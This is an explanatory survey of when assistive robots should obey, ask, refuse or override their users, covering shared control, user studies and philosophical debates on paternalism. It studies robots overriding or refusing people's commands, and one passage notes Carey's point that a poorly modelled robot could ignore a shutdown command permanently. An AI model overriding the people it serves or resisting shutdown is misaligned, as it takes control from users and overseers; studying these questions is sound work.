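The maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same with a wrong β as with the right one (Theorem 5). If its β is twice the true value, for example, its estimated weights are half their true size, but they still rank the actions in the same order.

The robot that averages has no such protection, because β determines how far each order moves it from its starting beliefs. With the coffee order, it brings tea if it assumes she is right 80% of the time and coffee if it assumes she is right 99% of the time. The maximum-likelihood robot brings coffee in both cases, but it is protected only against misjudging the amount of random noise in her orders. Consistent errors can still mislead it, as can treating a careful owner and an erratic child as equally reliable.

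### Missing features and a trial period

Some orders are not the best choice under any θ in the robot's model. For example, a robotic wheelchair might have three speeds and a model of the user with a single weight for speed. A positive weight makes fast the best choice and a negative weight makes slow the best, so no weight favors medium. The wheelchair will therefore never obey a request for medium, however often the user repeats it, because the model lacks a feature such as how comfortable each speed feels.

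Milli and colleagues tested this with simulated people. When the robot's model lacked features that mattered to the person, the robot was less obedient than it should have been. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model, and still reached the maximum advantage in the end. This is because every feature gives the robot another way to explain an order as deliberate. If the tea robot's model includes the day of the week, it may at first conclude from a Tuesday coffee order that its owner likes coffee on Tuesdays. Later orders will correct that idea, but they can't correct a model that has no feature for sleep. A designer in doubt should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

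The guarantee about first orders also gives the robot a way to test its model. During a trial period, the robot carries out every order and works out what it would have done if that order had been its first. A maximum-likelihood robot with an adequate model should have obeyed nearly every time, provided that few orders are ones no θ could explain. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. For example, if the wheelchair user asks for medium speed in four of her first ten orders, the robot's model fails on those four, and the robot stays obedient.

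Milli and colleagues used a trial of ten orders. The test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and made no difference when none were. Obeying for ten rounds also adds few mistakes, because a robot has little to gain from disobeying before it knows much. For the tea drinker who orders correctly 80% of the time, it adds about 1.2 wrong drinks compared with inferring from the first morning.

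The test catches only orders that the model can't explain one at a time. With just tea and coffee to choose from, any single order fits some weight, so the robot that serves the bad sleeper would pass the trial and then start bringing her tea. The robot also runs the test only once, so the trial won't reveal anything that begins to matter to her after the tenth order.

Carey also points out that a robot could pass the trial without being able to distinguish a better action from a worse one. If it records both under the same name and sees the person choose the better one every time, it predicts her choices perfectly. It could then perform the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, Carey notes, the robot could ignore the command for good.

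## How assistive robots act on a suspected mistake

A robot that suspects a mistake has options besides obeying, asking or overriding the person. Suppose a woman sorting her pills for the week puts Tuesday's blue pill in Monday's box, alongside Monday's blue pill. The table lists seven things the robot could do, starting with those that leave her the most control.

| Intervention | What the robot does | What she still controls |
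|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Waits, since she may notice when she gets to Tuesday | Everything |
| Inform | Says, "Monday's box has two blue pills." | Whether that is a problem, and what to do about it |
| Suggest | Says, "You could move one to Tuesday." | Whether to follow the suggestion |
| Ask for confirmation | Holds the lid open and asks, "Do you want two on Monday?" | The decision, once she has answered |
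| Adjust a movement | Steers the arm she is operating towards Tuesday's box | Part of the movement |
| Refuse | Leaves the lid open when she tells it to close the box | Whatever she can do without the robot |
| Act instead | Moves the pill to Tuesday's box | Whether to move it back |

Which response takes the most control from a person depends on the person and the situation. A refusal matters little to someone who can close the lid herself, but it stops someone who can move things only with the robot arm. A small adjustment that a person doesn't notice may take more control from her than an open refusal, because she can't object to it. If the robot stays silent, she keeps every choice but may take a double dose.

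### Matching help to need

*Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots* (Wilson and Tickle-Degnen, 2018) proposes that a robot should give as much help as the person needs and no more. It measures help on a scale borrowed from occupational therapy, which runs from 1 (spoken encouragement) to 9 (doing the whole task). The robot estimates the person's need on the same scale from how much progress she is making, how long she has been stuck, and whether she asks for help or looks at the robot. If she misplaces one pill, the robot might rate her need at 2 and say, "I think you made a mistake." If she then hesitates and looks up, the robot raises its estimate to 3 and tells her which pill to move.

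They measure how well the robot preserves her autonomy by

autonomy = (c − |need − assistance|) / c,

where c is the largest possible gap between need and assistance, or 8 on this scale. Level 5 help for a level 2 need scores 5/8, and so does level 2 help for a level 5 need. The formula therefore treats too little help as just as bad as too much. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen give a reason for counting too little help as harmful: someone who hears that she has made a mistake somewhere, but can't find it, may lose confidence and give up.

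They did not test the proposal on users. It is weak when a person is confidently wrong, because she doesn't hesitate or look at the robot, so most of the signs suggest that she needs no help. The formula also ignores how much harm a mistake could do. The robot would respond the same way to someone taking a second vitamin tablet as to someone taking a second heart pill, unless it also weighed that harm, as in the thresholds for asking and overriding.

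*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) describes a robot that uses speech and gaze to judge how much help a person needs. If a person working with pills looks back and forth between the pills and the robot, for example, the robot takes this as a request to check their work. The robot distinguishes five levels of need. At the lowest, the person is completely absorbed in the task and the robot should not interrupt. Wilson acknowledges that researchers still need a way to measure whether such a design supports autonomy.

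### Correcting a false belief

If a mistake comes from a false belief, the robot can often correct it just by telling the person a fact. But it has to decide which false beliefs are worth mentioning, since people are wrong about many things that don't matter to them at the time.

The robot in *MindHelper* keeps one record of where each object is and another of where each person thinks it is. It helps only when it concludes that a difference between the two is blocking what the person is trying to do. In one simulated scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he looks for it and can't find it, then takes the apple out of the refrigerator and hands it to him.

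The researchers connected several AI models to simulated homes and compared them with their own system, MindClaw. They counted how often each system stepped in at the right time when someone needed help, and how often it stayed silent the whole time when nobody needed it.

| System | Stepped in on time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 36% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
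| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

MindClaw almost never intervened needlessly, but it also failed to help in time in nearly two thirds of the cases where someone needed it. OneThinker, a model built for reasoning about video, made no needless interventions because it never intervened. A low rate of needless interventions therefore means little unless we also know how often the robot helped. With its record of people's beliefs removed, MindClaw completed no tasks.

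Handing David the apple is also more than he needs. If he can walk to the refrigerator, telling him where the apple is would correct his belief and let him get it himself. Fetching the object may be the right help for the simulated people who use wheelchairs or are children.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), the robot speaks up earlier, as soon as it knows what the person is about to do. In the paper's scenario, a woman goes out, leaving the house tidy, and her children throw a party that leaves most of the objects in the wrong place. When she comes home, the robot follows her through the rooms. It works out which objects were in her field of view and assumes she now knows where those are. It assumes she believes any other moved objects are still where she left them. When she decides to cook, the robot gives a language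 model the list of objects she is wrong about, and the model picks those that matter for cooking.

The test covered nine household activities at six points in a single simulated episode. Kolb and colleagues compared the model's choices with their manually written list of relevant objects. When the model considered all the objects at once, it found 86% of the relevant ones, but 44% of its picks were irrelevant. When it reasoned about each object separately, it found just 41% of the relevant ones, but only 23% of its picks were irrelevant.

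Kolb and colleagues prefer the more selective method because they expect people would rather get fewer notices than wrong ones. For every 100 relevant objects, the less selective method gives 45 more useful notices and about 55 more useless ones. By a rough estimate, it is the better choice if a useful notice helps a person at least 1.2 times as much as a useless one annoys her. That seems likely for someone who walks with difficulty and would otherwise search three rooms for a saucepan.

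The simulated person in this experiment noticed everything in her field of view. Real people overlook things in plain sight, and the robot would assume they knew about those things and say nothing. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a physical robot to check that it worked, but did not conduct a user study.

People presumably differ in how many notices they will tolerate. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) treats the frequency of notices as a preference for a robot to learn from each user, along with its speed and how close it comes. The study recruited ten adults with severe physical impairments and tested the robot in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. An operator controlled the robot's arm remotely, so the study is more about what people want from such a robot than what one can do by itself.

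### Sharing control of an arm or a wheelchair

Words are too slow for a mistake that happens in the middle of a movement. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the robot can correct the movement as she makes it. In the standard method, *policy blending*, the arm carries out a weighted average of two commands:

movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P.

U is the person's input, P is what the robot would do to reach the goal it predicts, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed with a user study that α should depend on the situation, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

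One simple rule sets the robot's confidence to 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target, and to zero beyond a distance D. Suppose that D is 40 cm, that α equals the confidence, and that a woman's tremor sends her command 40 degrees to the right of the cup she wants. When the arm is 30 cm from the cup, α is 0.25 and the arm moves about 30 degrees off course. At 10 cm, α is 0.75 and the arm is only about 10 degrees off.

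If the user was aiming for a glass 40 degrees to the right, the same calculation removes most of a deliberate movement. How well blending corrects slips therefore depends on how accurately the robot predicts the user's goal.

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, reports that obstacle-avoiding wheelchairs can give mobility to people who can't safely drive ordinary powered ones. The review adds that people can feel disempowered when an assistive robot misreads their goals. For instance, a chair that steers around every table would frustrate someone who wants to sit at one.

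### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that predicts one goal and then blends can't help much while several goals are equally likely. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, have the robot consider all the goals at once. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability b(g) of each goal g from the person's joystick commands, then chooses the movement a with the lowest expected cost:

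expected cost of a = Σ b(g) × cost of reaching g after a.

The sum runs over all the goals, and the cost includes a penalty for departing from her command.

For example, suppose a cup is ahead on the left and a canteen is ahead on the right. Leaving the penalty aside, the robot chooses the move with the shortest expected remaining distance to her goal. Moving the hand about 2.4 cm forward leaves it 6 cm from either object, while moving it the same distance left leaves it 5 cm from the cup and 9 cm from the canteen. If she is equally likely to want either object, the expected distance is 6 cm after moving forward and 7 cm after moving left. The robot therefore moves forward, which brings the hand closer to both objects. It moves left only once the probability that she wants the cup rises above 75%. A robot that waited until it was confident of one goal would leave her to do all the steering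 until then.

The name "hindsight optimization" comes from the robot's assumption that it will know the person's goal after its next movement. The robot assumes this because working out the best plan under uncertainty takes too much computation. As a result, it never moves the arm just to test how the person will react. Javdani and colleagues also update the probabilities only from what the person enters, never from where the arm goes. Otherwise, a robot that had drifted towards the cup would treat its own drift as evidence that the person wanted the cup.

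A study of ten people, all with experience in robotics, compared this method with blending. Each participant used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass with each system. The new method was significantly faster and needed significantly less input, but participants tended to prefer blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), the average was 2.9. When asked whether they would like to use each system, participants gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the new method 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people.

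The participants knew that the new method was faster. One said so, but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of" its own. Participants felt less in control with the new method, but they rated the two systems more similarly on whether the robot had done what they wanted. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because it was taking a route they wouldn't have chosen. Javdani and colleagues had expected participants to prefer the faster system, since people in earlier studies had accepted less control in return for speed.

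### Recent user studies

Shared control now often uses a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blend such a model's commands with a person's, using the same weighted average. When she leaves the joystick alone, the model has full control. When she moves it, one of three rules sets the model's share:

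- *takeover*, where α is 0 and she has full control
- *equal blending*, where α is 0.5
- *agreement*, where α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 × cos θ)) and θ is the angle between her command and the model's.

The agreement rule assumes that small differences are the person's mistakes and large ones are the model's. If her command differs from the model's by 40 degrees, α is 0.99, so the arm treats the difference as a slip and follows the model. At 90 degrees, the two commands get equal weight. At 120 degrees, α is 0.05, so the arm treats the difference as an error by the model and follows her. A person who wants a small change of direction therefore has to push much harder against the model than the change requires. Averaging can also be worse than following either command. If the model steers left around a vase and she steers right, the arm may go straight into it.

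Zhou and colleagues tested the rules on 14 people without disabilities, 13 of whom also used a physical arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The table shows the results with the physical arm. Workload is a questionnaire score from 0 to 100.

| Control | Success | Time under human control | Workload | First choice of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Person alone | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 | 0 people |
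| Takeover | 77.4% | 44% | 36.2 | 6 people |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 45% | 38.5 | 4 people |
| Agreement | 67.2% | 43% | 41.2 | 3 people |

These participants did better with help and also preferred it, so there was no trade-off like the one in the study by Javdani and colleagues. The rule that gave them full control as soon as they touched the joystick was both the most successful and the most popular. But the model failed more than nine times in ten by itself, so the participants were often correcting its mistakes, and the study provides less evidence about how a robot should correct theirs.

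Zhou and colleagues then tested the system in the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who moved large joysticks with his shoulders. He had been injured 20 years earlier and was very experienced with robot arms. With the physical arm, help cut his time by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. But the workload he reported was higher with help (36.7 to 44.2) than without it (27.5), and he ranked unassisted control first. He also ranked it first in the simulated tasks, even though help had made him faster and more successful there and two of the three rules had reduced his workload.

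He is only one person, had no training with the assistance, and didn't know which rule was active. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more practice might change his mind. But an experiment with able-bodied beginners would have missed his preference. An earlier project, Northwestern University's *Shared Control*, let people with and without spinal cord injuries tell the system how to divide control. Zhou and colleagues report that some of its 17 participants chose to keep more control even when this made their performance worse.

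People sometimes prefer automation even when it makes them feel less in control. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures*, a 2026 study of artificial limbs, compared manual control with two modes that were more automated. Its twelve participants rated their feeling of control at 4.17 out of 5 for manual control, against 3.25 and 2.25 for the other modes. But manual control was the least popular, with 3 of the 12 votes. The hybrid mode, one of the two more automated ones, scored highest for ease of use.

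Most of this evidence comes from short sessions. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have tested much of shared control in laboratories, where failures have minor consequences, and that relatively few systems have been used repeatedly at home. A single session can't show whether a person who uses an arm for every meal would come to trust its corrections or grow tired of fighting them.

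### Refusing a command

Guide dogs show how refusal can work. A blind person decides where to go and when to cross the road, and tells the dog to go forward. If a car is coming, a well-trained dog stays where it is, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*. The dog can do this without knowing its handler's destination or wider goals, because she plainly doesn't want to walk into a car and would withdraw the command if she could see the car. The dog only stops. It doesn't choose another destination, and she can give the command again once the road is clear.

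In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) observe that in most research, a good assistive robot is one that complies with commands. They compare two papers in which a robot may disobey because it understands what its handler intends. They discuss how such robots could work but don't test one.

A robot can explain why it refuses a command. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz programmed a small humanoid robot to check several conditions before it obeys, including whether it knows how to do the action, whether it is able to, whether the speaker has the authority to order it, and whether the action would break a rule or cause harm. In one demonstration, a man tells the robot to walk forward when it is near the edge of a table. The robot refuses and says that there is no support ahead. When he says he will catch it, it walks off the edge into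 his hands.

When a robot explains why it refused an instruction, the person learns what would change its decision and can supply a missing fact that might reverse the refusal. Without an explanation, the person would have to guess whether the robot had misheard, broken down or seen a danger. But the robot has to believe what the person tells it. Someone could promise to catch the robot and then let it fall, and someone who wants a second dose of painkillers could falsely say that her doctor has approved it.

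The robot must also recognise the danger before it can refuse a command. A wheelchair can stop at a kerb for an approaching car, as a guide dog would. But if it is halfway across the road and stops because it mistakes a shadow for a car, it leaves its user in the traffic, so the user needs a way to tell it to keep going.

### Help that nobody asked for

A robot can also act before the person gives a command or starts moving, by predicting what she will want. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, call this *unprompted* assistance and distinguish it from cases where the robot knows the goal. They argue that constantly instructing a robot is itself a burden, and cite research in which people preferred that robots learn their habits by watching.

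Researchers can judge a robot that acts on a suspected mistake by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it. The robot helps if it saves the person effort or lets her achieve something she would otherwise have missed, and it does harm if she has to undo its work. Earlier researchers usually tested robots against fixed recordings of people's routines. The person in a recording can't respond to what the robot does, so she never undoes it.

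Patel and Chernova built a simulation of three households in which the person can respond to the robot. If the robot puts a cereal bowl on the counter when the person had planned to eat at the table, a language model simulates whether she accepts this, undoes it or moves the bowl where she needs it. They also used a scripted person, who sticks to her routine and moves a misplaced object only when she comes to use it. Two published systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 on recordings, but scored 0.22 and 0.002 with the responsive person.

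The next table compares them with Patel and Chernova's own system, GAP, which is designed to infer the goals behind a person's routines. "Actions saved" is the number of actions the robot spares the person minus the number she takes to undo its work. "Actions disturbed" are those she still performs but has to change because the robot moved something. All figures are percentages of the actions she would have taken alone.

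| System | Actions saved, scripted person | Actions saved, responsive person | Actions disturbed, responsive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 30.8% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| Robot that knows her plans | 51.3% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

Every system appears to save work with the scripted person, but STREAK leaves the responsive person with about 260 things to do for every 100 she would have done alone. Its errors compound, much as they do in robots that learn by imitation.

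When a person undoes one of GAP's actions, GAP uses that to estimate how likely she is to accept each placement, and for a while it doesn't repeat the one she rejected. GAP also learns from rejected actions during training, and when Patel and Chernova trained it only on the robot actions that the scripted person had accepted, the share of her actions that it saved was 14.3 percentage points lower. With the responsive person, only 53% of the actions GAP took to prepare for something she hadn't started were useful, compared with 62% of those that helped with what she was already doing.

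No people took part in these tests. Patel and Chernova also value every saved action equally, so a robot gets full credit for laying the table for someone who enjoys doing it. Real users may object to unrequested help for reasons other than the extra work. Wilson describes a project in which people with visual impairments helped design a robot that guides blind visitors around a building. These co-designers didn't want the robot to approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted to decide for themselves whether and when to get help.

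## Paternalism and the right to decide badly

The people with visual impairments who didn't want a guide robot to approach them were resisting a mild form of paternalism. *Internal and External Paternalism*, which draws on work by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, defines paternalism as limiting another's liberty or interfering with her decisions, without her consent or with no regard for her preferences, for her own good.

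A robot that tells a woman her jar holds salt is not being paternalistic, because it leaves the decision to her. An arm that smooths out her tremor is not paternalistic either, because she asked it to. A car that won't let its drunk owner drive also protects other people, so her own good is only part of the reason. But a robot that secretly gives her decaffeinated coffee so that she sleeps better meets all three conditions for paternalism, even if she never finds out, because it interferes with her choice, without her consent, for her own good.

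### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger. A *soft* paternalist would stop him by force, but only to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

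In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) contrasts two views that came after Mill's. Joel Feinberg held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Dworkin concluded, roughly, that restrictions may be justified if they make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life. Dworkin's test could allow a robot to refuse cigarettes to a smoker who knows every fact about smoking, while Feinberg's would allow this only if her craving made the request nonvoluntary.

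Much therefore depends on what makes a choice involuntary. Not knowing that the bridge is unsafe clearly does, and so does being too drunk to understand a warning. But researchers have given robots models of people who plan only a few steps ahead, forget things or are impatient, and almost any unwise choice fits one of these models. A robot that treated every such bias as making a choice involuntary would be a hard paternalist in practice, even if it was meant to be a soft one. A narrower test would count a choice as involuntary only if one true sentence would change the person's mind. That covers the man at the bridge and the woman with the salt, but not a smoker who already knows the risks.

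### The wrong train

London and Heidari adapt a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one wants the A train uptown. Absorbed in the conversation, he says goodbye and jumps onto a downtown train. His friend follows, grabs his hand and drags him off. He is upset until she tells him it was the wrong train.

London and Heidari take three conditions for justified paternalism from Goldman and add the last one below.

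- *Knowledge of her values:* the helper knows what the person would choose if she were well informed and had thought about it.
- *Ignorance:* the person doesn't know some fact that would lead her to choose it.
- *No chance to explain:* the helper can't tell her in time for her to choose for herself.
- *Proportionality:* the burden on her doesn't outweigh what she risks losing.

The friend on the platform would have failed the proportionality test if she had stopped the whole train from leaving or injured him to keep him off it.

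Most assistive robots can talk, so they will seldom lack a chance to explain themselves. A woman sorting her pills will be at the table for several minutes, which gives a robot time to tell her about a misplaced pill, so it should not move the pill silently. A powered wheelchair that stops two seconds before a car passes has no time to explain first. Under these conditions, a robot would usually be justified in overriding a person for only a few seconds, and would then explain why it did so.

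Goldman's conditions are stricter than the rule that compares the expected losses from obeying, asking and overriding. In the example of the solicitor's letter, asking a question has a loss of 1 and refusing a sound order has a loss of 10. A robot that is 95% sure the order is a mistake has an expected loss of only 0.5 if it overrides, so it overrides under that rule. Under Goldman's conditions it should ask, because asking is possible.

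A designer could bring the calculation into line by charging the robot a fixed amount, k, whenever it overrides someone without asking, even if it turns out to be right. If q is the probability that the order is a mistake, the expected cost of overriding becomes

k + 10 × (1 − q).

If the penalty for overriding, k, is at least 1, overriding is never better than asking a person who always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, k must be at least 3 for this to hold. The penalty makes sense only if a person loses something even when the robot is right to override her.

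### Serving a person's own values

The main defence of the inferring robot is that it doesn't impose anyone else's values. The man on the platform wanted to go uptown, and his friend got him there. London and Heidari think people accept this kind of interference because it serves the man's goals and not his friend's. The same defence seems to apply to a robot that works from a good estimate of what its owner would endorse on reflection.

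The defence that the robot serves the user's own values doesn't address the complaint that it decides for the user. Someone whose friend always ordered for her in restaurants might get exactly the meals she would have picked and still want him to stop.

Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. One is utilitarian and can establish only a presumption against interference. If that presumption rests on people usually knowing their own interests best, a sufficiently accurate robot could defeat it. The other rests on the value of free choice itself, which remains however accurate the robot is. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, similarly describes a right of autonomy that paternalism violates regardless of its consequences. The charge k is a poor substitute for such a right, because high enough stakes will outweigh any fixed charge.

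London and Heidari avoid adding everything up into one number. In their model, each way of living gets a separate score for each thing the person values. An interaction with her is permissible only if, for each of her best options, she can still reach something at least as good in every respect. An option counts as one of her best if no other available option beats it in one respect and at least equals it in the rest. Invented scores for the widow who is choosing where to live show what this rules out:

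| Home | Independence | Safety | Single score, with 60% of the weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own flat | 9 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Sheltered housing | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Damp basement | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A robot that maximises the single score would steer her into sheltered housing. London and Heidari's condition forbids it from closing off the flat, because sheltered housing offers less independence, but doesn't forbid it from closing off the basement, which is worse than the flat in both respects. Someone who thinks she is entitled to choose even the basement needs the stronger claim that the decision is hers. London and Heidari present their condition as necessary but not sufficient, and they don't intend anyone to program it into a machine.

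People also learn from their errors. London and Heidari note, following Aristotle, that people develop abilities by exercising them. Suppose a man who is learning to cook again after a stroke burns ten dinners in a hundred, and burning two of them would teach him enough to halve that rate. A robot that rescues every dinner prevents those two errors, but he will still burn ten in a hundred when he cooks without it. This matters less to someone who never cooks without the robot and doesn't care about the skill.

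The estimate may also be wrong. Goldman's conditions require the helper to know what the person would choose, but London and Heidari expect helpers to be badly calibrated about this and so to impose mistaken restrictions often. Even a perfectly calibrated robot that overrides its owner once a day, always with 95% confidence, will wrongly override her about 18 times a year, and she can't use its confidence to identify the mistakes because it is the same every time.

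Finally, an override may be *hard to contest*. The man on the platform can shake off his friend's hand, but a person in a robotic wheelchair can't push the chair forward against its brakes. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, review evidence that a robot's physical presence can make it more persuasive, and suggest that people may find a robot's adaptations harder to ignore or disengage from than a program's. An override can also prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that would show it was wrong. If the chair stops at the same kerb every morning, neither its user nor its software gets evidence of whether she could have crossed safely.

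### Interference by robots and by people

Ho argues in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that a human may have a better reason than a robot to interfere, even when the same interference would be justified for both. The robots in Ho's argument act without supervision and follow moral rules, but they have no feelings and are not persons.

Some reasons apply only to particular people. A mother has a reason to make her obese seven-year-old son lose weight, and his doctor doesn't share that reason. Ho argues that all humans have a reason of this kind to help one another, simply because they are human. The idea comes from P. F. Strawson, who observed that people normally expect goodwill from each other and react with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness to how others treat them. A robot has no goodwill or ill will, so it isn't part of these relationships.

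In Ho's central case, Tom is seriously ill, suffers great pain and has carefully decided to end his life. A robot stops him. In another version, a passer-by, Rachel, tries to talk him out of it, fails, and then stops him. Ho assumes that both interventions are justified but finds Rachel's less awful because she acts out of care and because Tom can resent her, which may relieve some of his anger, whereas resenting a machine is pointless.

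Ho concludes that, other things equal, paternalism by a human is easier to justify than paternalism by a robot, so the same act may be permissible for a human but not for a robot. Other things are often not equal, since a robot may be stronger or faster than anyone nearby, and Ho accepts that this can outweigh the human's extra reason.

A critic might reply that the robot only carries out the wishes of whoever deployed it, so its user can direct his gratitude or resentment at them. Ho agrees that those people are the proper targets. This narrows the difference between Rachel and the robot, but Rachel is there to hear Tom's reasons and can change her mind, while a designer in another city can't. That difference doesn't depend on Strawson's theory, and it is a reason to have a robot call a person whenever there is time.

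Another of Ho's examples is awkward for the argument. Jane falls on some stairs and tells a stranger, Charlie, that she can get up by herself. Ho thinks Charlie might still give her a hand and say that he was glad to help, though he later adds that helping her up directly would be less appropriate than asking again. Many disabled people would say that they far too often meet strangers who help them after being told not to.

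### Dignity of risk and ableist paternalism

Some disability advocates have put spikes on their wheelchair handles to stop strangers from pushing them without asking, according to Thisability (2025). Objections to unrequested help have a long history. In 1972, Robert Perske wrote about the *dignity of risk* for people with intellectual disabilities. He argued that overprotection denies people the ordinary risks through which they grow, and that safety can be degrading.

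Most adults may ski, drink or skip their medicine without anyone's approval. If a disabled woman needs a robot in order to cook, and the robot blocks any choice it rates as unwise, she has to meet a standard that her neighbours don't. The robot can assess every risk correctly and still treat her unequally. A designer can test for this by asking whether the robot would stop a non-disabled owner from doing the same thing at the same risk.

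Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, call the unequal treatment *ableist paternalism*. The term refers to well-meaning interference based on the assumption that people need help, rescue or instruction just because they are disabled. It includes unwanted help, treating adults as children, and dismissing people's decisions because they supposedly don't know what they want.

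Ghosh and colleagues' main example is María, an older woman who recently had a stroke and now has trouble with her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. She dislikes the idea. If he imposes the robot on her, its mere presence is paternalistic, and so is every alert it sends without her consent. Ghosh and colleagues want María and Matthew to decide together, but they leave open what should happen if the two can't agree.

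London and Heidari discuss a similar case, in which a relative wants an older woman monitored for her safety, but she cares more about her privacy. They class the monitoring as unjustified paternalism because it serves the relative's idea of what is good for her. They add that he could get her to accept it through coercion, by threatening to withdraw help she depends on, or through deception, by hiding how much the system records. A robot that learned from her apparent acceptance would infer the wrong preference.

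Ghosh and colleagues prefer the term *robot-mediated paternalism*, because a robot has no intentions and people designed its behaviour. They apply the term whenever a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. This is broader than the usual definition. A robot that suggests healthy recipes as part of a plan to change a user's diet would count if the user didn't know about the plan, even if they could ignore every recipe.

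Ghosh and colleagues' 2024 paper is conceptual, drawing on disability studies, care theory and robot ethics, and reports no user study. It proposes looking for paternalism at three levels: inequalities of power among the people involved, how the robot is designed and deployed, and how it interacts with its user. A stair-climbing wheelchair shows why the first two levels matter. It might obey its user perfectly, but Ghosh and colleagues call such chairs impressive and impractical because they leave inaccessible buildings as they are. They plan a checklist of questions for designers instead of universal rules. The paper doesn't establish how often assistive robots behave paternalistically, or which designs prevent it.

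Respecting a person's decisions is compatible with helping her. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers published between 2011 and 2025 on technology for social accessibility. Designers mostly pursued independence, while disabled people's accounts showed many preferences for *interdependence*, in which people rely on one another. A robot that withholds help so that its user does more by herself can therefore also be paternalistic. If she would like her sister to button her coat, the robot should not make her practise doing it herself.

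### Dementia

Ghosh and colleagues accept that safety may require carers to override the decisions of someone with dementia. They regard autonomy as a matter of degree, so carers should still support as much of it as they can.

Dementia makes it harder to say what a person would endorse on reflection. Suppose a woman refused meat for fifty years on principle. She now has dementia, sees a neighbour eating sausages, and asks her robot for some. She enjoys them and asks again the next day, though she would have been appalled by this before she had dementia.

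London and Heidari cite the legal standard of *substituted judgment*, under which a proxy tries to decide as the person would if she understood her situation, given the goals and values she has expressed. This standard seems to favour the fifty years. Critics object that proxies often can't tell what someone would want in particular circumstances. London and Heidari's model covers only adults who are competent to make their own decisions, so it doesn't settle the case.

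Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier convictions of a person with dementia should override her present wishes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's convictions about how her life should go keep their authority after she has forgotten them. Rebecca Dresser replied that the present person has interests of her own, and that nobody can fully foresee what dementia will be like for her. Agnieszka Jaworska added that many people with dementia can still value things as well as crave them. On that view, a robot should pay attention to whether the person takes pride in a choice, gives reasons for it or returns to it on different days.

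Goldman's conditions become dangerously easy to satisfy here. If she forgets each explanation within a minute, the robot can always claim that it had no chance to explain. Whether it may intervene then depends mostly on proportionality. Refusing her the sausages would upset her every day to uphold a principle she no longer remembers, and would not protect her from any harm. If she tries to walk out into the snow at night in her slippers, it would be proportionate for the robot to keep the door shut for a few minutes while it calls someone.

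It would be better to ask her early. With suitable tools, people with early-stage dementia can program a robot to fit their interests and needs. She could record which wishes should take priority later and who should settle doubtful cases, though Dresser's point about foresight applies to those instructions too.

### Consent in advance

A person can authorise a robot to override her. London and Heidari describe a man who knows he sends messages he regrets when drunk. Before he goes out, he installs software that blocks his messages unless he solves some arithmetic problems. An older person might similarly have a system disconnect scam calls, or prevent her from buying gift cards after a scam call.

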